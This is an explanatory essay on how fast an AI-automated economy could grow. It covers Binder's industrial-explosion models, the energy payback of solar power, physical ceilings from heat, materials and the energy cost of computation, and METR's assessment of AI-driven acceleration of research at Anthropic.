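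If construction takes half a year and people save half their output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If construction takes a year and people save 30 per cent, about today's rate, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

The size of the initial investment has relatively little effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13 per cent of national output into an automated sector, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve years. The automated sector grows exponentially, so if it starts smaller, it needs only a few more doublings to reach the same size.

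These are the fastest paths open to a planner who knows every figure in the tables and makes no mistakes. Real investors would have to discover which industries were short of capacity, and they would bid against each other for the same machine tools, which is why Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. The model also assumes that robots can already do all the work, although in practice builders would need time to learn how to use them.

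### Cheaper machines and older methods

So far Binder had assumed that robots would work exactly as people do now. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* drops that assumption. Robots need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and AI managers might bring ordinary plants closer to the standard of the best. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would also suit a fast-growing economy, because a machine built to last thirty years would spend most of its life in an economy far larger than the one that built it. Where companies now buy expensive equipment to save on wages, cheap robot labour could do some of the work instead. Together with construction delays cut to the shortest anyone has achieved, these changes give a growth rate of 1.28 a year.

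Older methods of production would allow still faster growth. According to Binder, the Von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed for each unit of output. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. Using the best method from five different years raises the rate in the model to between 1.69 and 1.84.

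Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Parts of it are guesswork. The AI system Claude supplied the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built, and Binder says no measurements support them. He is most confident about removing offices and other facilities for people, which on its own gives a rate of 0.88 a year.

Delays become more important as growth speeds up. Suppose that machines build new capacity at a rate r, but each addition takes T years to start work. The growth rate then satisfies

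g = re^(−gT)

With a delay of one year, r = 1 gives a growth rate of 0.57. Making the machines ten times as productive (r = 10) only roughly triples the rate, to 1.75. Past a certain point, shortening the delay increases growth more than making the machines more productive.

A commenter on Part 3 suggested using smaller machines to speed up growth further. Many industrial processes run faster at small scale, and the commenter estimated that a factory at one fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. But furnaces and electric motors do not follow this pattern, and the small factory would eventually have to make full-sized goods.

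### Energy payback as a speed limit

An economy cannot grow faster than its energy supply for long, however well its factories work. Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited their growth, panels could multiply at no more than 10 per cent a day, doubling about once a week. The artificial plants Moore proposed in 1956 would have faced the same limit.

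In the last part of his series, Binder modelled an all-electric American economy that runs on today's large solar farms. The farms take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build them, including the energy used by their suppliers. Machine tools can produce enough to replace themselves in about four weeks, and steel mills in under three, so power is by far the slowest part of the loop. Power limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the economy as a whole could grow at only 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months.

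Most of the material in a modern solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder asked how little energy a solar system would take to build if it had to last only one year. His panel is a plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that can capture sunlight in a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. With its staples, the panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary one.

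Each square metre takes 4.08 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours. Including cables and electrical equipment raises this to 1.7 days, and adding batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raises it to about ten days.

The payback time of a panel leaves out the energy used to build the factories that make the panels. In a slow-growing economy, that energy is spread over many years of output. But in an economy growing at a rate g, the average age of the factories is only 1/g, so when growth is fast, each product accounts for a much larger share. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about 16 days to use as much energy as went into building it. Spread over a year's production, that construction energy adds 4 per cent to the energy needed to make the cell's aluminium. In an economy growing by 5.4 per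 cent a day, it adds 86 per cent.

Binder writes the full payback time as T₀ + Sg, where T₀ is the payback time if factories were free and S measures how much energy the factories themselves embody. Growth can be no faster than one divided by this payback time, so its upper limit satisfies

Sg² + T₀g = 1

For the system with batteries and a long power line, T₀ is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, which means a doubling every 13 days instead of every seven. Construction and processing delays lengthen it further:

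| Solar system | Energy payback (days) | Shortest doubling time with free factories (days) | Counting factories (days) | Counting factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used locally, no batteries | 1.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used locally, with batteries | 4.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with batteries | 10.4 | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

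The delays in the last column include a week for refining copper and the wait for sunrise after workers install a new field of solar panels. When Binder added up to twelve days of transport or idle time at every step in the supply chain, the shortest doubling times stayed between about ten days and a month.

A LessWrong commenter told Davidson and Hadshar that the time solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them would slow the multiplication of their robots. Another replied that nothing in physics fixes this time at a year, since duckweed can double in a day or two. Binder's design supports the reply, but nobody has built it. It uses perovskite solar cells, which convert up to 28 per cent of sunlight into electricity in the laboratory, but manufacturers do not yet mass-produce them, and moisture damages perovskite. The design's batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, and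 existing tests have run for only hundreds of hours.

These doubling times also account only for limits on the energy supply. In Binder's model of the present American economy, without offices and other facilities for people, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year. Making energy free raises it only to about 1.5, a doubling every five and a half months. To double in weeks, the economy would also need machine tools, robots and vehicles that could reproduce much faster than today's, and Binder gives no design for those.

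Chips are a likely obstacle. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to pass through a factory. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would be almost fifty times larger by the time a batch was finished, so chipmakers would have to start almost fifty times as many chips as the economy needed that day. Cutting production time to 30 days, as Part 3 assumes AI could do, would reduce that multiple to less than four.

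### The case for modest growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that it would add about 1 per cent to American output over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will get no better than it was in 2023. Acemoglu's calculation covers the tasks that AI might automate soon, while Binder's assumes that AI has automated every task.

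If automation is gradual, growth may not jump even as machines take over many jobs. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that a company switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Binder's economy instead grows because it can build its own workers, but this has little effect until robots can do nearly everything.

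Samuel Hammond made a broader case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which predates Binder's series and addresses an earlier report by Davidson and similar models. He expected AI to speed up science a great deal but struggled to imagine the economy sustaining explosive growth, by which he meant about 30 per cent a year, ten times the historical rate. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from the same year, the proponent put the chance of such growth at 65 per cent once AI automates most human tasks.

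In those models, output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines and AI systems. Hammond objected that the predicted growth depends on the exact value of α. If α is slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth slows, but if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite in a finite time.

Setting α at 1, as Binder's model does, is reasonable if machines can reproduce every input, because two identical sets of mines, mills and factories should then produce twice as much as one. Machines cannot reproduce land or rich ore, so the true value is probably a little lower, but that would matter less than Hammond suggests. If α were 0.95 and the stock of machines grew a thousandfold, the growth rate would still be about 71 per cent of its original value, ignoring wear. Diminishing returns would eventually stop explosive growth, but possibly only after many doublings.

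Hammond also cited a 2020 finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in America halves every 13 years. Binder's calculation assumes no research beyond what it takes to replace workers, so the finding does not affect it. The finding is a stronger objection to Davidson and Hadshar's argument, in which later doublings come faster only because the technology keeps improving.

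Hammond also argues that production needs consumers. If owners spent all their income on more machines, he writes, output would outrun demand and profits would collapse, leaving the equivalent of China's empty new cities. He adds that people would spend a growing share of their income on services that machines cannot easily improve, as has happened with child care. Binder accepts that human services will become relatively expensive, but he measures physical output rather than GDP. Steel production could double every year while GDP grew more modestly, because abundant steel would be cheap. Binder also expects rival countries to keep reinvesting for military reasons, and governments building weapons do not need consumers. But this shows only that some governments would have a motive for rapid growth, and private companies might stop expanding much sooner.

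### Workers and governments

Complete automation is the assumption that matters most. Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do would not slow growth for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he writes, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. That is a little more than four doublings, so if production doubled every year, the shortage would arrive in the fifth year. Production could then grow only as fast as the workforce unless somebody automated the remaining tasks, much as a factory with 95 per cent closure depends on its imports. The estimate also assumes that the freed workers could learn the work, which is less likely if the remaining tasks need rare skills.

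Economists could also have overlooked a bottleneck. An interviewee in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* notes that this could make their growth predictions either too high or too low. The bottleneck might stop growth even in an economy that had solved all its other problems. But if it has already been holding growth back, AI might remove it and produce more growth than the models predict.

Governments would also have to allow the construction. Part 3 includes no time for permits or other regulation, and none of the calculations accounts for a war or a financial crisis. Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but could hardly prevent one, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer and better armed than the rest. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence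 of how likely it is. Input-output tables can show how much steel a new factory needs, but the odds also depend on whether AI learns to do the work and whether governments let it.

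## How far off the physical ceilings are

If AI learns the work and governments allow the construction, an automated economy might double every few months or years. How many times it could double depends on its ceilings. A ceiling C times as high as the present level is log₂C doublings away, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings and a millionfold about twenty.

### Energy and heat

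Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. The Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, according to figures quoted in *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper. It reflects 30 per cent of this and absorbs the rest, which is about 6,000 times what people use. Human energy use would match the absorbed sunlight after 12.6 doublings.

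Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes and the air, the light of a lamp warms the walls that absorb it, and a computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat immediately. Refining a metal stores some energy in it, but the metal releases that energy when it corrodes. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more.

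A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. The Earth as a whole radiates like a body at 255 degrees, and the greenhouse effect keeps the ground about 33 degrees warmer than that. If the Earth absorbs sunlight S and machines add heat P, the ground warms by

ΔT = 255 × [(1 + P/S)^(1/4) − 1]

provided that the greenhouse effect stays the same. The heat from present energy use comes to about 0.01 degrees. Larger amounts of warming would need:

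| Warming of the ground | Energy use compared with today | Doublings, or years at one doubling a year | Years at 2 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 95 times | 6.6 | 230 |
| 3°C | 290 times | 8.2 | 290 |
| 10°C | 1,000 times | 10.0 | 350 |
| 85°C, so that water boils | 13,000 times | 13.7 | 480 |

These figures overstate how far energy use could grow, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect this to warm the Earth by about 3°C once such effects are complete. Machines would release that much heat at about 2,000 terawatts, a hundred times present energy use. Reaching that level would take 6.6 doublings instead of 8.2.

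Solar power usually adds less heat than fuel does, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But panels add heat if they are darker than whatever they cover. Suppose panels absorb 95 of every 100 units of sunlight and turn 20 into electricity. On desert that reflects 35 units, they absorb 30 more than the bare ground would, which adds 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Over dark sea that reflects 10 units, they add only 0.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

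This ceiling depends partly on how much damage people accept, because no law of physics would stop an economy from growing once it had warmed the Earth by 3°C. People could also raise the ceiling by shading the Earth from space or moving some industry off the planet. A shade that blocked 1 per cent of sunlight would offset about 1,200 terawatts, 60 times present energy use.

### Whether value can grow without energy

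The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), uses the same radiation law to argue that physical growth must end within centuries. He starts from 18 terawatts and lets energy use grow by 2.3 per cent a year, roughly its historical rate, which multiplies it by ten each century. At that rate, energy use would pass all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years, the whole output of the Sun in 1,300, and the combined output of every star in the Milky Way in 2,400. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the speed of light would end the growth long before the energy ran out. Murphy offers these figures to show that such growth is absurd, and he expects energy use to stop growing much sooner. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that even growth of about 1 per cent a year in energy use could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand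 years.

Murphy had earlier taken the argument further in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, his account of a dinner conversation with an economics professor. He thinks economic growth must end soon after physical growth does. Better efficiency could prolong growth only for a while, since electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into work, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. If physical goods made up half the economy when their production stopped growing, and the economy still grew tenfold a century, food, energy and materials would shrink to 5 per cent of the economy after one century and 0.5 per cent after two. Murphy considers this ludicrous, because one person could afford to buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that their share of spending cannot fall below some minimum, and that the rest of the economy must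 stop growing once they reach it.

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Murphy on Growth Limits* that a minimum share for energy would not stop growth. He uses a standard formula,

U = E^a N^(1−a)

where U is how well off people are, E is energy and N is everything else. At competitive prices, people always spend the share a of their income on energy. If a is 0.1 and the energy supply is fixed, a thousandfold increase in N still makes people 500 times better off.

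The formula assumes that more of everything else can always make up for a lack of energy. If every medical consultation or virtual world uses at least a little energy, a fixed supply limits how many there can be, though not how good each one is. Hanson doubts that quality can improve exponentially forever. If virtual worlds improved by 4 per cent a year, they would be a billion times better after 529 years. For that to be true, people would have to be willing to risk half of what they enjoy now for a one in two billion chance of the later design.

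Murphy and Hanson agree that energy use on Earth must level off within centuries and that exponential growth must end, but they disagree about why. Hanson's objection does not strengthen a forecast of self-multiplying machines, because robots and factories need energy and materials no matter how much people value the products.

### Materials and land

The thin solar panels in Binder's study of energy payback deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre. Covering all the world's land with them would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is 300 times present energy use, or 8.2 doublings. Covering 5 per cent of the land would supply 300 terawatts, which allows about four doublings.

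Binder also calculated how much of each of nine elements his solar power system would need. The table compares these amounts with reserves, which miners could profitably extract today, and resources, which include known deposits that are too expensive to mine. The last column divides the reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 1,000 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed to cover all land (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Resources (million tonnes) | Power that would use up reserves (terawatts) |
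|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | not given | 60 |
| Iodine | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | 70 |
| Tin | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | not given | 480 |
| Nickel | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 | 540 |
| Copper | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Lead | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Iron | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3,200 |
| Zinc | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | more than all land could supply |
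| Carbon | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 | more than all land could supply |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, less than two doublings from today. The panels use both in the layers that capture sunlight. Sea water contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

Nickel and copper are harder to replace on this scale. Known resources of nickel would run out at about 1,350 terawatts and those of copper at about 1,700. Unless prospectors find more, Binder's figures imply that copper would run short before panels covered a third of the land, although he writes that this would happen only once they covered most of it. Nearly all the nickel goes into the batteries, so a different electrode would save most of it. Much of the copper goes into cables, which could use thicker wires of aluminium,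 a far more common metal. Engineers would have to change the design, but these shortages need not stop growth, and Jevons's forecast for coal shows how easily people overlook substitutes.

The table covers only the power system, not the robots and factories it would run. It also leaves out the material lost when panels are replaced. The panels are designed to last only a year, so their materials need almost complete recycling. At 1,000 terawatts, building the system would leave only 96 million tonnes of today's copper reserves, and losing a tenth of the copper at each yearly replacement would take another 88 million tonnes a year.

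### The least energy a computation needs

An AI economy with a fixed energy supply could still grow by getting more computation from each joule. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy.

Imagine a memory that stores one bit as the position of a single gas molecule, in the left half of a box for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, a piston has to leave the molecule in the left half wherever it started, which halves the space open to it. In Carnot's ideal engine, compressing a gas by a factor of r at constant temperature gave off heat equal to nRT ln r. For one molecule and a factor of 2, this becomes

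E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At 27°C, or 300 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The limit is the same for every kind of memory. Cooling a chip reduces the cost of each erasure, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the whole saving in removing the heat.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers. Such an operation turns two numbers into one, so it discards at least 16 bits. If intermediate steps bring the total to 20 bits, the operation needs at least about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The H100 uses about twelve million times as much, so its energy efficiency would have to double 23 or 24 times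 to reach that limit.

Ho and colleagues estimate a much nearer ceiling for the present kind of chip. A reliable switch needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy. Even a simple operation with 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and charging the wires between them probably takes more energy than the switching. Combining the plausible ranges for each quantity, they estimate that efficiency could improve about 200-fold over the H100, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, and if efficiency doubled every year it would take less than eight.

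This estimate does not cover reversible computers, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards and recover the energy in their circuits instead of losing it as heat. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer discards information, so such machines could in principle go below it. But engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to build them.

### How far AI could improve

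Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds software and chip production to this calculation. It measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing that older software would need to get the same result.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² times (range 10⁹ to 10¹⁵) | 40 (30 to 50) |
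| Better chips of the present kind | 200 times | 8 |
| Better chips of any kind, up to Landauer's limit | about 10⁶ times | 20 |
| More chips, using sunlight on Earth | about 10⁵ times | 17 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | a further 10⁹ times | 30 |

Better software, chips improved up to Landauer's limit and more chip production on Earth could together increase effective compute about 10²³ times. Using the Sun's whole output would raise that to 10³². These increases sound less extreme when measured as jumps in ability. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that each recent jump on the scale of GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about a thousand times more effective compute. If that relationship held, better software would allow about four more such jumps.

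The software estimate is the least certain because no law of physics supports it. Forethought estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, software could improve 100,000-fold just by learning as efficiently as a person. Better teaching material and better methods than the brain's might multiply that gain by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. But the published range leaves out the wide uncertainty about the brain's processing power.

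The estimate for chip production on Earth is probably too high. It assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold and that solar power could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold, to about 60,000 terawatts. That is ten times what Binder's panels could collect from all the land on Earth. Using his figure lowers the estimate by a factor of ten, or about three doublings. Forethought calls the whole calculation a rough research note, and Davidson and colleagues label their numbers "very rough".

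### How soon fast growth reaches a ceiling

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that physical limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century, because energy use alone could increase by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. This is a good argument about the start of such growth, since an economy on a logistic curve still grows at 99 per cent of its full rate when it is at 1 per cent of its ceiling. But energy use growing at 30 per cent a year would increase by that factor in only 26 to 35 years, or in 10 to 13 years if it doubled annually.

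The time it takes to reach a ceiling is

t = (ln C)/r

where r is the growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith use this formula to find when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, and get about a thousand years at 1 per cent growth but only 67 at 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. *The Kelvin Limit* points out that people could not survive on the Earth long before then.

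The 67-year estimate applies AI's growth rate to all the world's energy use from now on. But Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity use at only 1.5 per cent in 2024. Growing at 15 per cent a year, AI would take about 40 years to match the energy people now use for everything, delaying boiling from 67 years away to about 107. Even that starting share looks too high, since Forethought puts all data centres at 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity use and AI at only 10 to 20 per cent of that. A share five to ten times smaller would add another 11 to 15 years.

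If growth is fast, a large error in estimating a ceiling makes only a small difference to the date when growth reaches it. A ceiling ten times higher allows 3.3 more doublings, which take 116 years at 2 per cent growth a year but little more than three years at one doubling a year.

The difference is smaller still if growth accelerates. Suppose the first doubling of energy use takes a year and each later one takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, as in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots. Energy use would reach the level that causes 3°C of warming after about four years, when its next doubling would take 55 days. If the ceiling were a thousand times higher, energy use would reach it only eight months later, but by then it would be doubling in less than six days. Davidson and colleagues argue that higher limits allow a faster maximum rate of progress because they give progress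 more time to accelerate.

The number of robots could grow by a larger factor than total energy use, because so few robots exist today. Forethought estimates that people have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion of them at 100 watts each, about the power of a human body. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to build the robots and run everything else they use. If each robot needed as much energy as the average person's share of world energy use, about 2,400 watts, the same sunlight could support 4 trillion robots, between four and five doublings fewer.

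Forethought extends past cost reductions over this billionfold increase and calculates that, near the ceiling, the number of robots could double every few days, every few hours or in less than a second. No factory could build a robot as quickly as the last figure requires, so past cost trends cannot continue all the way to the ceiling. Energy payback alone would limit growth sooner, since Binder's solar power system with batteries and long power lines cannot double in less than about 16 days.

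## AI systems that speed up AI research

Many researchers expect the next runaway feedback loop to begin in software, because companies can copy software much faster than they can build robots. AI systems already write code, run experiments and monitor training at the companies that develop them, and the resulting models help build their successors. This is a partial version of the loop Good described in 1965. People still choose the research problems and judge the results, and outside suppliers provide chips, electricity and money.

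### Three loops with different delays

Davidson and colleagues separate the AI feedback loop into three, according to what AI improves:

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Find better training methods and data | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to refit factories and produce the chips | 65% |
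| Chip production | Use robots to build and run more chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% |

The percentages are rough judgements that assume AI already does all the work in the loop and no regulation or war interferes. The estimate rises to 75 per cent if software and chip technology improve together, and to 90 per cent if chip production improves as well.

The feedback loop in which robots build chip factories is the most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest, because each round takes years. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories, so production should grow at least exponentially until materials run short. The loop in which AI systems improve AI software has the shortest delay, but its returns are the least certain.

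Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research before chip research, and chip research before chip production. AI companies have records of their own programming work to train on, and a computer can often check whether code runs. Chip engineers mostly work at other companies, learn much of their craft from one another, and test their ideas on physical equipment. A feedback loop in software could therefore raise efficiency a thousandfold before the easy gains run out, after which further progress would depend on the slower feedback loops in chip research and production.

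### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, which take four months to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run 2,000 researchers. But the easiest improvements have already been made, so the next doubling takes more work. The 2,000 researchers finish it in 3.6 months if it takes 1.78 times as much work as the first, but need 4.8 months if it takes 2.38 times as much. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before.

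Economists state this condition as a ratio, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. The loop accelerates if the ratio is above 1, which is the same as saying that the exponent e in the earlier growth equation is positive. For a ratio n, each doubling takes 2^(1/n) times as much work as the last:

| Ratio n | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months taken by successive doublings | Time for a thousandfold gain |
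|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.66 times | 4, 11.3, 32, 90.5 … | about 6,000 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 4, 4.8, 5.7, 6.7 … | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 4, 4, 4, 4 … | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 … | 2.1 years |
| 3.6 | 1.21 times | 4, 2.4, 1.5, 0.9 … | 10 months |

Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range spans the table from the top row to the bottom, so the evidence on past efficiency gains barely narrows the answer. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of computing, from 0.8 to 3.5, also fall on both sides of 1.

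The lower rows also leave out the time it takes to train a model. With a ratio of 1.2, the fourth doubling takes 2.8 months, slightly less than the three months a training run takes. From then on, actual progress would fall behind the table unless training also got faster. Smaller changes to a finished model take less time, so some improvements could still come between training runs.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this kind of efficiency-driven growth a labour explosion, because the company gets more researchers but not more intelligent ones. It treats the model as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more capable.

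### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

In the example, the workforce doubles on the same chips, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold and the chips available for experiments do not increase, most new ideas may have to wait to be tested.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

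(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

A harsher model supposes that half of every project goes on waiting for experiments, and that no amount of labour can shorten the wait. The speed of progress with fixed computing power would then be:

| Increase in research labour | Greenblatt's formula | Half of the time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
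| 100 times | 12.6 times | just under 2 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | just under 2 times |

In the harsher model the loop breaks almost at once. Greenblatt's formula always rewards more labour, but it also makes acceleration harder. With the chips fixed, doubling the labour counts as only 0.55 of a doubling of total research input. Efficiency would therefore have to double at least 1.8 times for each doubling of total input, a threshold near the middle of Epoch AI's range. (The estimate of 1.2 already refers to labour alone, so it needs no second discount.)

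Either model could be wrong. More efficient software reduces the compute that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. But some methods may be useful only in very large AI models. In that case, researchers without more chips could not benefit from them, however many small tests they ran.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the computing power devoted to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by using more on other models, so they evidently had other experiments they wanted to run. The figures do not show how much those experiments added to progress.

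So far, AI companies have not had to work with a fixed number of chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. A single company can outgrow the chip industry only by taking a larger share of its output, and that share cannot grow indefinitely. Because companies have kept adding chips, nobody has yet observed the software loop running without a growing supply of them.

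### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of this feedback loop comes from METR, which measures AI time horizons. Its staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

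METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

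The result also depends on the index's scale, as measured progress in chess depends on the Elo scale. Comparing the two slopes assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024. The result depends on which models are included, too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

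Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

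Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when the pace of progress roughly doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

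### What caused the speed-up

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called the figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. Its evaluators were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli objects that training is only one use of chips. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company also has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Arguably, AI still caused the extra purchases, but the software loop cannot make the chips, just as the lunar factory could not make its vitamin parts.

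After METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length before answering. Nobody credited that change to AI agents, which were then too weak to do much research. Anthropic's scores began a similar faster rise in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

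The timing fits this explanation, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives it some support. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attributed to reasoning models. But nostalgebraist had no access to the redacted evidence behind METR's judgement.

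A better training method raises the pace once and then leaves it steady, as at OpenAI after 2024, whereas research done by AI should keep raising the pace as the models improve. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

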